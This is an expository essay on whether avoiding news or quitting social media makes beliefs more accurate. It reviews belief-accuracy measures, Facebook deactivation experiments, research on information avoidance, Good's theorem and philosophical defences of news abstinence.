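# Does Cutting Back on News and Social Media Make Beliefs More Accurate?

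## The question and how belief accuracy is measured

Many people limit their news and social media use. Some want the time back or find the news depressing, and some expect to believe fewer false things. *Bad News Overload?* (Richter, 2026) reported that 42 percent of respondents across 48 countries sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29 percent in 2017. The figures come from the yearly Digital News Report of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Economists and political scientists have run experiments in which they paid Facebook users to stay off Facebook and then quizzed them about current events.

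A person who deliberately takes in less media might end up with more accurate beliefs because they encounter fewer rumours, or less accurate ones because they encounter less reporting. They might also just hold fewer beliefs about public affairs. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need a measure of how well a person's beliefs match the facts, with credit both for accepting truths and for rejecting falsehoods. Much of the disagreement over cutting back depends on how to award that credit.

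### Four ways of taking in less

"Cutting back" covers several acts. *The psychology of digital disconnection*, an article in the magazine In-Mind, counts leaving a platform altogether, avoiding negative news and switching off notifications as disconnection, as long as the person chooses to do so. *Opt-out, abstain, unplug. A systematic review of the voluntary digital disconnection literature* (Nassen, Vandebosch and colleagues, 2023) found that the field is fragmented, with little agreement on its basic concepts. For belief accuracy, it helps to separate four acts, because each removes a different mix of true and false material from what a person sees.

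Quitting a platform means closing or suspending an account. People often call a voluntary, temporary break a digital detox. Someone who quits loses everything on the platform at once, including rumours, holiday photographs and links to newspaper articles. The effect on beliefs depends on what the platform was supplying and on substitution, which is whatever the person does with the freed time and attention.

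News avoidance means deliberately turning away from news, sometimes or often, wherever it appears. A news avoider may still spend hours on Instagram. The survey category is loose because someone who switches off the radio during a bad week and someone who has not read a newspaper in years can both say they avoid the news "sometimes".

Filtering is narrower, because the person ignores only the sources they judge unworthy of attention and keeps using others. Psychologists call this critical ignoring. It could remove falsehoods and leave truths in place, but only if the person picks the right sources to drop.

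Friction is a small barrier that makes media slower or harder to use without removing it, such as a daily time cap or a pause before an app opens. It reduces how much a person sees but doesn't directly change the proportion that is true.

### Accepting truths and rejecting falsehoods

A test of belief accuracy needs both true and false statements. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue that the simplest test, showing people false claims and counting how many they believe, is a poor one. A person can score well on it by believing almost nothing. Disbelieving a truth can also mean holding a false belief. For example, someone who rejects accurate reports that a vaccine works may well think that it does not. The usual summary of results from a test with both kinds of statement is discernment, the rate at which a person accepts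 true claims minus the rate at which they accept false ones.

Suppose that two people, Ruth and Tom, each judge eight headlines, four true and four false.

| Reader | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Correct judgements | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Tom | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

Ruth and Tom have identical scores but different problems. Ruth is credulous. She knows about everything that happened, but she also believes two things that did not. Tom is uninformed. He believes none of the false claims, but he has missed or dismissed half of the real events. Suppose Ruth leaves social media and a month later answers exactly as Tom does. She has lost all of her false beliefs and half of her true ones, yet her count of correct judgements and her discernment are unchanged.

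For this reason, Guay and colleagues recommend reporting discernment first and then the effects on true and false items separately. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 67 articles on how people judge headlines, adds a second measure for the same purpose. This measure, skepticism bias, is a person's error rate on true news minus their error rate on false news. A positive value means that the person doubts true news more than they believe false news. Ruth's skepticism bias is 0 − 0.5, or −0.5, and Tom's is 0.5 − 0, or +0.5.

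Ruth and Tom make the same number of errors, so which of them is better off depends on which kind of error is worse. If missing a truth is twice as bad as believing a falsehood, Tom's two errors count for four points and Ruth's for two. If believing a falsehood is twice as bad, Ruth does worse. Guay and colleagues accept either weighting but want researchers to state their choice before they collect data. One reason they give for putting more weight on truths is that true news is far more common than false news.

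An even split of true and false headlines is convenient for a quiz but may differ greatly from what a person actually reads. If Ruth and Tom each saw 95 true stories and five false ones, and accepted them at the same rates as before, Ruth would judge 97.5 of the hundred correctly on average, and Tom 52.5. These scores count every error equally, though one false belief about a medicine may matter more than a dozen missed stories about parliament. Still, anyone who defends Tom's position on grounds of accuracy has to argue that the falsehoods he avoids are unusually harmful, or that the truths he misses hardly matter.

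### Doubt, guesses and "don't know"

Tom may not be ignorant at all. He may have seen all four true headlines and believed only two. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, borrow a theory from the study of perception to separate two things that a simple score mixes up. One is truth sensitivity, the ability to tell true claims from false. The other is the acceptance threshold, or how plausible any claim must seem before the person accepts it. (They add that people often set a lower threshold for claims that suit their existing views.)

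Ruth and Tom could differ only in their threshold for believing a headline. Suppose both rank the eight headlines in the same order of plausibility, with the four true ones on top, but Tom believes the top two and Ruth the top six. Both can sort true from false perfectly, and either would score eight out of eight by believing only the top four. If time away from social media makes people warier of everything they read, they will believe fewer falsehoods without getting any better at spotting them.

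Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, extend this criticism to studies that use rating scales. They modelled people who rate headlines from 1 to 7, and held constant how well those people could tell true from false. The average gap between true and false headlines was about 1.0 points when the raters spread their answers over the whole scale, and about 2.2 when they mostly used 1s and 7s. Higham and colleagues prefer the area under the ROC curve, which barely changed between their scenarios. It is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen true headline seems more believable than a randomly chosen false one. Their objection is sound, but it concerns people's ability to tell true from false more than what they end up believing. For someone deciding whether to quit Facebook, a change in how readily they accept headlines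 is a real change in beliefs, and it can be seen in the separate acceptance rates for true and false headlines.

A measure of belief accuracy also has to score people who do not know the answer. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, the working paper on a Facebook experiment before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked participants to mark 15 statements as true, false or unsure. Seven came from recent stories on six large news sites. Three were altered versions of such stories, including one that placed President Trump at the funeral of Senator John McCain, to which he was reportedly not invited. The other five came from fake news stories that fact-checkers had rated false. Participants earned one point for a correct answer and half a point for "unsure", with separate scores for the ten news statements and the five fakes.

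Under this rule, a person who answers "unsure" to everything gets five out of ten on the news, the same as the average for someone who flips a coin. That seems fair, since neither knows anything. But the rule also breaks the tie between Ruth and Tom if Tom marks his two missed headlines "unsure" instead of "false". He rises to seven out of eight while Ruth stays at six, even though his discernment is still 0.5 because he accepts the same headlines as before. And a person who forgets a rumour, going from "true" to "unsure", gains half a point on the fake news score without learning that the rumour was false.

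A confident wrong answer may not reflect a firm belief. Political scientists usually reserve the word misperception for a false belief that someone holds, not a guess made to answer a survey question. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, tested the difference by asking the same people the same questions twice. People who had claimed complete certainty about a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 0.95 the second time, while those who had claimed complete certainty about a wrong answer gave that answer only about 0.75. Graham concludes that many such wrong answers are guesses from related but misleading information. According to Graham, offering "don't know" as an option screens out blind guessers but does not isolate firm believers. A fall in wrong answers after a break from social media could therefore mean that people hold fewer false beliefs or only that they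 have fewer mistaken hunches, and a single quiz usually can't show which.

The choice of quiz items also matters. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) used two tests. In the test of news knowledge, people had to tell recent events from plausible events that had not happened. In the other, which they call fact knowledge, people had to tell true statements from misinformation then circulating, on subjects such as COVID-19 and fraudulent ballots. Someone who has stopped following the news could do badly on the first test and well on the second.

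### How a deactivation experiment works

A survey that compares people who use Facebook with people who have left it cannot isolate the effect of leaving, because the two groups probably differed beforehand in age, politics and interest in news. A deactivation experiment deals with this by paying randomly chosen users to switch off their accounts and comparing them with users who keep theirs. Because the assignment is random, any later difference between large groups that is bigger than chance would produce comes from the assignment.

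The 2020 election study used this method on the largest scale. Meta, which owns both platforms, placed invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million US Facebook users, and 673,388 of them clicked. Of these, 52,821 agreed to take part and said they would deactivate for $150. The main analysis covered the 19,857 who completed a first survey, used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day, and had records that the researchers could link to platform data. They made up fewer than two in every thousand people invited. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble the wider population of users on characteristics such as party and education, but it still excluded people who would not deactivate for the amount offered.

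The researchers randomly assigned 27 percent of participants to the deactivation group, which was paid $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The other 73 percent formed the control group and were paid $25 to stay off for one week. The control group also had to quit so that the two groups' experiences would differ only in length and payment, and neither group would be much more likely to drop out or to guess what answers the researchers wanted. The study therefore compares the groups over the five weeks after the control group had returned.

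In the 2018 study, Allcott and colleagues had everyone deactivate Facebook for 24 hours and set the payment for a four-week break differently. Each participant named the lowest sum they would accept for the four weeks, and a computer then revealed an offer it had drawn beforehand. Since the named price could not change the offer, nobody gained by exaggerating. Nearly all offers were either $102 or nothing, and the researchers compared only people whose price was below $102. Otherwise the control group would have included people too attached to Facebook to leave for that sum, while the group that quit would not.

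Some participants assigned to deactivate their accounts use the platform anyway. To detect this, the 2018 study used a program that checked the deactivation group's public profile pages about four times a day. In 2020, participants could log back in at any time but would forfeit the payment. On a typical day, about 15 percent of the deactivation group used the platform, compared with roughly 90 percent of the control group, so deactivation cut the share of people using it by about 83 percent.

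Because some people assigned to quit log back in, a trial yields two estimates. The effect of being assigned to quit (the intent-to-treat effect) compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, whether or not they complied. The effect of quitting divides that difference by the fall in use. If the deactivation group scored 0.05 units lower on a quiz and its use had fallen by 83 percent, quitting would lower scores by about 0.05 ÷ 0.83, or 0.06 units. This calculation assumes that assignment changes beliefs only by changing use of the platform, and the result applies to people who left because of the payment. Allcott and colleagues make the effect of quitting their main estimate in the 2020 study. That estimate is more useful to a person considering leaving, while the effect of assignment is more useful to a government or school considering asking people to leave.

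Both estimates include the effects of whatever participants did instead of using Facebook. One participant might read a newspaper and another might watch YouTube, and the trial averages over these different treatments. This kind of trial also cannot measure what would happen if everyone left at once, because the participants' friends stayed on the platform and news outlets kept publishing for it.

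### Effect sizes and null results

One quiz may have ten questions and another fifteen, so researchers usually compare results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how spread out scores are. If scores on a ten-point quiz have an SD of two points, an effect of 0.1 SD is a fifth of a point, or one extra correct answer for every five people. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the 2020 study's control groups, college graduates scored 0.54 SD higher than other participants on news knowledge and 0.57 SD higher on fact knowledge. An effect of 0.1 SD is less than a fifth of either gap, which is small, though it may still matter when it applies to millions of people.

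Chance affects every such estimate, and the 95 percent confidence interval indicates by how much. It is constructed so that, if a trial were repeated many times, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect. The interval matters most when a trial finds "no significant effect", because the true effect may be tiny or the trial may be too imprecise to tell. For example, two trials might both estimate a gain in accuracy of 0.02 SD. If the first has an interval from −0.02 to 0.06, its data are hard to reconcile with anything but a tiny effect, which is evidence that quitting makes little difference. An interval from −0.30 to 0.34 in the second trial would be compatible with a loss or a gain more than half the size of the gap between graduates and non-graduates, so that trial would provide hardly any evidence either way.

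Deactivation had no significant effect on whether people voted in 2020, and the intervals excluded changes larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Voting is not a measure of knowledge, but the narrow intervals make this an example of a good null result. The researchers tested many outcomes at once, which raises the odds that one will look significant by chance, so they set a stricter standard for significance. Some of their intervals therefore exclude zero even though the result does not meet that standard.

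A narrow interval around zero can also mislead if the score is an average. The main knowledge score in the 2020 study combines news knowledge, fact knowledge and a test of the candidates' policy positions. If quitting lowered news knowledge and raised fact knowledge by similar amounts, the combined score would hardly change, and only the separate results would show both effects.

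## Why people avoid information and when not knowing is rational

People avoid information for different reasons, and the reason affects which facts they miss. Someone who stops reading about a war because it upsets them will lose track of the war, while someone who never reads the other side's columnists will miss whatever those columnists get right. Neither is trying to become more accurate, though either might by accident. Economists and psychologists have studied these motives mostly in medicine and finance, where it is fairly clear what a person has chosen not to learn, so applying their findings to news takes some guesswork.

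### What counts as avoidance

People do not choose to be ignorant of most of the things they don't know. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research in economics and psychology, therefore sets two conditions for active avoidance. The person must know that the information exists, and they must either have free access to it or be unwilling to take it even if it were free. Someone who skips a free medical test probably does not want to know the result, but someone who skips an expensive one may only be saving money. Some people will pay not to know. In one experiment described in the review, 5 percent of participants would give up $10 rather than learn whether they had herpes simplex virus type 1. For type 2, a sexually transmitted infection that most of them considered more serious, 16 percent would.

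By this standard, most unread news does not count as avoided, because reading it takes time. In *Homo Ignorans*, Hertwig and Engel (2016) use a broader idea, deliberate ignorance, which they define as the conscious choice not to seek or use knowledge. This includes knowledge that takes time to acquire, so it would cover a person who deletes a news app to get more work done. It would also cover someone who hears a fact and decides to disregard it. They argue that such choices are not anomalies and have important functions, since people sometimes want to remain uncertain.

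Neither definition covers everything a person loses by quitting a platform. Someone who deletes Facebook to get away from quarrelling relatives also stops seeing the local newspaper's posts, even though they never chose to avoid local news.

### Protecting feelings

Economists have traditionally assumed that information is valuable only if it leads to better decisions. On that assumption, people would refuse free information only to gain a strategic advantage. Golman and colleagues explain many other refusals by treating beliefs as pleasant or unpleasant in themselves, so a person may prefer not to form a painful one.

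This theory predicts that people will avoid information they suspect is bad. Investors, for example, log in to their retirement accounts less often when the stock market has fallen, which economists call the ostrich effect. The theory also predicts more avoidance when people can do nothing about the news. In one study of genetic testing, between 33 and 47 percent of people were willing to take a test for a condition with no treatment, compared with 80 to 93 percent when a treatment existed. But people sometimes avoid useful information too. Golman and colleagues also cite evidence that women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are steady or disappearing.

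Sweeny, Melnyk and Miller (2010) reviewed research on why people avoid information, when they are more likely to do so and who is most prone to it. *Behavioral Obligation and Information Avoidance* describes three kinds of consequence that people may fear: what the information would make them think, what it would make them feel and what it would oblige them to do. Golman and colleagues discuss a laboratory game involving obligation, in which one player chose how to divide money with a partner. The player could learn, privately and at no cost, whether the option that paid them most would also be good for the partner, but only 56 percent chose to find out. Similarly, a newspaper reader might skip reports of a famine to avoid feeling pressure to donate.

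A reader who wants to protect their feelings will probably drop war, crime and climate change first, and keep sport. Because they are choosing by subject and not by accuracy, they will miss both true and false reports on the frightening subjects. They may then assume the best about those subjects instead of suspending judgement. For example, many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, decline the genetic test. Golman and colleagues report that untested people make life decisions indistinguishable from those of people who have tested negative, and very different from those of people who know they carry the disease.

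People may avoid information because they expect to regret learning it, not only because they expect bad news. In two studies, one about romantic relationships and the other about ratings of physical attractiveness, *Predictors of Information Avoidance* found that avoiders and seekers had similar expectations of what the information would contain. Avoiders, however, anticipated more regret from finding out and less from staying ignorant. The tendency to avoid information may partly be a lasting trait, since investors who checked their accounts less after market falls in 2007 tended to do so again in 2008, when market conditions were very different. But Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2019) wrote in *Measuring Information Preferences* that researchers knew little about who avoids information, because most studies had tested a single decision in a single setting.

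### Protecting existing beliefs

Some information is unpleasant only because it contradicts what a person already thinks. In his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people dislike this conflict and try to prevent it. In one experiment, German managers each read about a firm considering relocation and decided whether it should move. Groups of five could then request up to five more arguments for the move and up to five against. Every group requested more arguments supporting the majority's view than opposing it, and the imbalance was greatest in groups whose members already agreed.

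People have more to lose from doubting a belief when they have acted on it. Golman and colleagues give the example of a devout Catholic, who has spent more time, money and effort on the church than a casual believer has. But people can become defensive about almost anything. In another study, participants who had picked between two artworks without seeing either one looked for comments supporting their choice just as much as participants who had seen both.

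The desire to avoid contrary evidence is probably the worst of these motives for accuracy. A person who avoids such evidence keeps their true beliefs, but also keeps errors that it might have corrected. They can do this while following the news for three hours a day, so the total amount of media someone consumes is weak evidence of whether they are avoiding information in this sense. Cutting that total in half need not change the slant of what remains.

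Reading both sides is not a reliable cure either, because people can take in a fact and still refuse its implications. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side found fault with the study it disliked, and their views ended up further apart. Golman and colleagues count this kind of biased interpretation as a form of information avoidance. They also cite research in which the people with the highest scientific literacy held the most polarized beliefs about climate change, so people who are good at evaluating evidence do not necessarily evaluate it fairly.

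### Saving attention and guarding against bias

People have limited attention, and economists call it rational inattention when they ignore whatever is least worth the effort. Golman and colleagues don't count this as avoidance, because following the news takes time, but it probably explains a good deal of unread news. If people are rationally inattentive, they should drop whatever is least useful to them personally. For many people that includes most political news, because one vote rarely decides an election, while tomorrow's weather affects what they wear. This should leave gaps in their knowledge with no particular slant. Someone who ignores trade policy to save time is more likely to answer "don't know" to a question about tariffs than to hold a false belief about them.

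Guarding against bias or manipulation is the only one of these motives that aims at accuracy. An examiner who covers the names on exam papers gives up true information because it might distort the marking. Similarly, someone judging whether a surgeon made a sensible decision will judge more fairly before learning whether the patient survived, because of hindsight bias, the mistaken feeling that an outcome was foreseeable all along. True information does harm in these cases only because the person cannot help giving it too much weight.

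People seem to be poor at recognising such cases. Golman and colleagues discuss the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of informed people to assume that others know what they know. They find little if any evidence that people avoid information to escape this bias, and in one study participants even paid for information that distorted their judgements and lost them money. This evidence covers only one bias, and some people may still leave social media to escape rumours. But it is unwise to assume that people who avoid information are choosing what makes their beliefs more accurate.

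Avoiding information can also protect people from manipulation. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a player in a game can defeat an opponent's opening move by committing not to observe it, if the move's only purpose is to influence the player. Similarly, a voter who never sees political adverts cannot respond to them. In Schelling's games, the opponent knows about the commitment and may decide not to make the move. But a campaign that sends adverts to millions of people will not notice one person's absence, so someone who leaves a platform is protected but doesn't change what anyone publishes.

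Critical ignoring means choosing sources with this motive. The other motives lead people to choose by mood, agreement or usefulness, none of which is a good guide to whether a report is true.

### How common news avoidance is, and the reasons people give

News avoidance was 42 percent in the 2026 Digital News Report, compared with 40 percent in each of the two previous years. Jim Egan, the report's lead author, calls this basically unchanged in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), though avoidance rose noticeably in Denmark and Norway. Ireland recorded its highest level yet, according to DCU's *News avoidance at highest it has ever been in Ireland* (2026). Avoidance differs greatly between countries, with 63 percent in Bulgaria and 11 percent in Japan in 2025.

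Mitali Mukherjee, the institute's director, calls avoidance "as much an attitude as it is a behaviour" on the same podcast, and the figures for young people support her. About 42 percent of them say they sometimes or often avoid the news, close to the average for all ages. Yet the Reuters Institute also found that only 64 percent of 18-to-24-year-olds follow the news daily, compared with 87 percent of people aged 55 and over. Many young people evidently see little news without thinking of themselves as avoiding it.

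The Reuters Institute distinguishes consistent avoiders, who typically have little interest in news and less education, from selective avoiders, who struggle with the volume of news and protect themselves by skipping it at certain times or skipping certain topics. In Spain, where 37 percent avoided the news in 2026, the University of Navarra (2026) found that a lack of interest made avoidance 2.5 times as likely.

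The institute asked avoiders for their reasons in 2025, and the trade publication Press Gazette (2025) reported some of the answers:

| Reason for avoiding the news | Share of avoiders |
|---|---|
| It has a negative effect on my mood | 39% |
| The amount of news wears me out | 31% |
| Too much coverage of war and conflict | 30% |
| Too much coverage of politics | 29% |

The first answer is about feelings, and the second is at least partly about attention. Younger people were more likely to say the news left them feeling powerless, which fits the finding that people avoid bad news when they cannot act on it. They were also more likely to say it led to toxic arguments or had little to do with their lives. People under 35 were much more likely to find the news too hard to follow.

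None of these answers is about avoiding false beliefs. Accuracy may still play some part, because the Reuters Institute links avoidance closely to low trust in the news, and people who think journalists lie may avoid the news to protect themselves from being misled. But the most common complaint is that the news is depressing, which doesn't mean that it is inaccurate.

### Good's theorem

A person's motive for avoiding information does not determine whether they would be better off with it. In 1967 the mathematician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding, and expects to gain if the evidence might change the decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

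Suppose Ruth thinks there is an even chance that her tap water is unsafe. Boiling it causes her 3 points of trouble whether or not the water is safe. Drinking it unboiled causes none if the water is safe and 10 points if it isn't, for an average of 5. With nothing else to go on, she boils it.

Now she can read a free local bulletin that is right 80 percent of the time. If it reports that the water is unsafe, she boils it as before, at a cost of 3. If it reports that the water is safe, the chance of harm falls to 20 percent and drinking it unboiled costs only 2 on average, so she doesn't boil it. The two reports are equally likely, so her average cost falls to 2.5.

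The general proof follows the same pattern. Someone who ignores the evidence has to pick one act to cover every possible finding. Someone who looks can pick the best act for each finding, and is free to stick with the original act if nothing better turns up. Let P(e) be the probability of finding e, and let U(A | e) be the expected value of act A given that finding. Then:

max over A of [ Σ P(e) × U(A | e) ] ≤ Σ P(e) × [ max over A of U(A | e) ]

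The left side is the value of deciding now, and the right side is the value of looking first.

Several of the proof's assumptions don't hold for real readers. It assumes that evidence takes no time to gather, but it usually does, as with reading the news. It also gives beliefs no value apart from the actions they lead to, so Ruth's worry about the water matters only through what she does about it. If the worry itself matters, a person can reasonably decline a test for an untreatable disease. Saving time and protecting peace of mind are good reasons to avoid some news, but neither is a reason to expect more accurate beliefs.

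The proof also assumes that knowing a fact will not weaken a person's motivation or self-control. Students in Greece had to take a national exam twice, and until a policy change they could see their own and their peers' scores before the second attempt. Those who learned that they were behind their peers presumably had a more accurate view of their own standing, but they did 0.3 SD worse the second time than students in the cohorts that did not see the scores.

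For belief accuracy, the theorem's most important assumption is that the reasoner updates correctly, revising each belief by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. The participants in the death penalty experiment did not do this. The theorem also concerns what a person should expect given their own beliefs. Ruth expects to gain from the bulletin because she believes it is right 80 percent of the time. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, she still pays 3 whenever it reports unsafe water, but trusting its reassurances now costs her 4 on average, because they are wrong 40 percent of the time. Her overall cost is 3.5, which is more than if she had never read the bulletin.

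### When a reader trusts a source too much

The same loss can occur when no decision is at stake. The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probability a person gives to a claim. It is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A person who gives a claim a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not it is true.

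Suppose this person reads a source that they treat as 80 percent reliable. They move to 0.8 if it reports that the claim is true, and to 0.2 if it reports that the claim is false. When the source is right, they end up 0.2 from the truth and score 0.04. When it is wrong, they end up 0.8 from the truth and score 0.64. If the source's true reliability is a, their expected score is 0.04a + 0.64(1 − a), or 0.64 − 0.6a. This is lower than 0.25 only if a is greater than 0.65. A source that is right 60 percent of the time, though better than a coin toss, therefore makes this reader less accurate on average.

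A reader who trusts the source exactly as much as its accuracy warrants moves to a instead of 0.8. Their expected score is a(1 − a), which is below 0.25 whenever the source is more accurate than chance.

| True reliability of the source | Score without reading | Score if the reader assumes 80% | Score if the reader knows the reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
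| 65% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The break-even point is halfway between 50 percent and the reliability that the reader assumes. Someone who treats a source as 95 percent reliable benefits from it only if it is right more than 72.5 percent of the time. Trusting a source too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. In the last row, the reader underrates a source that is right 90 percent of the time and loses only 0.01 compared with someone who knows its quality.

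Repetition makes overconfidence worse. If two friends share the same rumour and the reader takes them for independent witnesses, each 80 percent reliable, the reader's confidence rises to about 94 percent. The rumour's original source then has to be right more than 72 percent of the time for reading to help, instead of 65 percent. With more copies, this threshold rises toward a limit of 75 percent. A reader who begins with a well-founded probability of 0.9 has less to learn than one who begins at 0.5, so even for a single report the source has to be right about 68 percent of the time.

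All of this depends on scoring confidence. On a quiz that counts only right and wrong answers, a reader with no prior view who follows a source that is right 60 percent of the time scores 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the reader's Brier score is worse because they are too sure of their wrong answers. A study that records only "true" or "false" could therefore find that a mediocre source improves people's knowledge, while one that also measures confidence finds the opposite.

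Instead of giving up the source, the reader could trust it less. If they treat it as 65 percent reliable instead of 80, they gain as long as it is right more than 57.5 percent of the time, so a source that is right 60 percent of the time is still worth reading. But someone who cannot help believing most of what they read there would have more accurate beliefs if they didn't read it.

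## The case for cutting back on news and social media

Defenders of cutting back think that many people trust their news sources too much and cannot easily stop. Some are philosophers who ask when ignorance can be good for a person's beliefs. Others write for a general audience and argue that daily news is mostly useless even when it is true.

### Gaining truth and avoiding error

The American philosopher William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that anyone who wants knowledge has two aims, which can conflict: "We must know the truth; and we must avoid error." Someone who believed everything they heard would pick up every truth in it, but also every lie. They could avoid all error by believing nothing, but then they would know nothing. Giving up a source favours avoiding error over knowing the truth, because a person no longer picks up either falsehoods or truths from it.

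How much of a loss this is depends on how a person weighs the two aims. Suppose each true belief earns one point, each false belief loses w points, and having no belief scores zero. If a source gives a reader T true beliefs and F false ones, the reader scores higher without it only if wF is greater than T. Ruth would gain 95 true beliefs from her 95 true stories and an average of 2.5 false beliefs from her five false ones. Abstaining would improve her score only if a false belief counted more than 38 times as much as a true one.

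James himself cared more about gaining truth than about avoiding error. He was answering the English mathematician and philosopher William Clifford, who argued in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. Like Clifford, people who give up the news to avoid being misled put avoiding error first.

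### Bernecker's defence of news abstinence

In *An epistemic defense of news abstinence*, Bernecker (2021) asks whether a person could have good reason to ignore the news for the sake of truth alone, apart from the usual complaints that it wastes time and causes stress. He uses "news abstinence" to mean temporarily ignoring the news on certain topics or from certain sources. The essay is a chapter in *The Epistemology of Fake News* (Bernecker, Flowerree and Grundmann, 2021).

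The argument begins with an unusually broad definition of fake news as news that leads, or is likely to lead, a large part of its intended audience to false beliefs. Such news may be true, and nobody has to intend to mislead. Bernecker's example is a report that burglaries in a neighbourhood rose by 20 percent after immigrants moved in. The figure may be correct, but readers will probably infer that the immigrants caused the rise.

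News can also mislead by leaving things out. Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher, says people have "coverage reliability" when they can count on hearing about relevant events soon after they happen. Bernecker defines a fake news environment as one where people encounter fake news or lack such coverage, even though they could reasonably expect better. A castaway on a desert island gets no news but isn't in a fake news environment, because nobody there expects reliable coverage. The definition applies to particular topics and sources, so one person might be in a fake news environment for vaccines but not for football.

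Bernecker concludes that the safest way to avoid relying on a dubious report is not to see it. He doubts that people can protect themselves by reading everything and withholding judgement, because false claims often continue to influence people after a correction (the continued influence effect). He cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which detailed corrections made people believe a false claim less but did not reliably remove its later influence.

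He then has to explain how ignorance could be good for someone who values truth. One answer is that some truths, such as the number of grains of sand on a beach, are not worth the effort of learning. Another is that knowing something can bias a person's judgment, which is why researchers often hide who is getting the drug in a trial and examiners cover students' names.

Bernecker rejects a third possible answer, that people may avoid evidence because it would mislead them. Suppose a witness sees a man steal a library book, and the man's mother later blames his twin. She has dementia and there is no twin, but a witness who heard her statement without knowing this might stop trusting what they saw. They would have been better off not hearing it. But they would have had good reason to avoid it as misleading only if they already knew it was, and then hearing it would have done no harm. For the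 same reason, a partisan cannot justify skipping the other side's reports merely by calling them misleading.

Bernecker concludes that a person may temporarily ignore the news on a topic or from a source if two conditions hold:

1. The person is in a fake news environment, or has good reason to believe so.
2. It is mentally difficult or time-consuming to tell genuine news from fake, or to find genuine news.

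He gives two arguments for this conclusion. The first relies on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Reading the news in a fake news environment is not such a process. If people also ought to form beliefs in whatever way brings them the most truth and the least error, then abstaining is required, not just permitted. The second argument, which does not depend on reliabilism, is that a person who thinks most reports on a subject are untrustworthy has a reason to doubt any belief they would get from those reports, so they lose little by not reading them.

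The two conditions are easier to meet than the reasoning behind them suggests, because almost any large news source sometimes misleads its audience. But Bernecker also says that abstaining makes sense when someone has reason to think that the news gives them more false beliefs than true ones, or only irrelevant truths. Comparing false with true beliefs sets w at 1 in the scoring above, and Ruth, with 95 true beliefs and 2.5 false ones, is far below the threshold. A feed devoted to miracle cures might reach it, but a public broadcaster's evening bulletin almost certainly would not.

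### Checking back and relying on friends

Someone who has stopped following a source cannot easily tell what they have missed or whether the source has improved. Bernecker accepts this and requires the abstainer to check the source from time to time. But his second condition is that the abstainer has trouble telling genuine news from fake, so they may not learn much from a quick look.

He suggests using one source to judge another, such as relying on National Public Radio, a US broadcaster, to decide whether the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, is unreliable. But someone with a source that good can use it instead. His argument therefore supports dropping particular sources, which is critical ignoring, much better than it supports dropping a whole subject.

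Abstainers also hear news from other people. If a trusted friend repeats a false story from a website the abstainer has given up, the abstainer may believe it without knowing where it came from. Bernecker admits that false stories are arguably harder to spot when they come from friends, and that a person who picks up the same falsehoods this way gains nothing by abstaining. He replies that people fall for fake news mainly because they do not think analytically or because it suits their politics, not because they know too little. That may be true, but ignorance could also be a cause, since someone who knows that an election has taken place will not believe a story that the government has cancelled it.

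Goldberg, in another chapter of the same collection, describes how much everyone depends on the people around them. People tend to pass on stories they accept and drop stories they reject, so they filter the news for each other. An abstainer whose friends read carefully will hear mostly true and important stories, but one whose friends spread rumours will hear mostly rumours and have less independent knowledge to check them against. One person can leave the filtering to friends with little harm to anyone, but if everybody in a group stopped following the news, nobody would be left to catch mistakes.

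Another worry is that abstainers will surround themselves with people who agree with them. Bernecker replies that they need not learn to distrust outsiders, as members of an echo chamber do, and that if they miss information by accident, they can look it up. However, he concedes that they will encounter disagreement less often and may become overconfident. Overconfidence could make their beliefs less accurate on measures that take confidence into account, such as the Brier score, even if they acquire no new false beliefs.

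### Closed-mindedness in a hostile environment

In *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?*, Battaly defends a stronger kind of refusal, closed-mindedness. She defines it as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options, such as a rival theory or contrary evidence. She considers it a vice ordinarily but a virtue in an environment full of falsehoods and attempts to mislead. Her examples of such environments include George Orwell's *1984*, where the government lies, and the film *Idiocracy*, where falsehoods spread through neglect.

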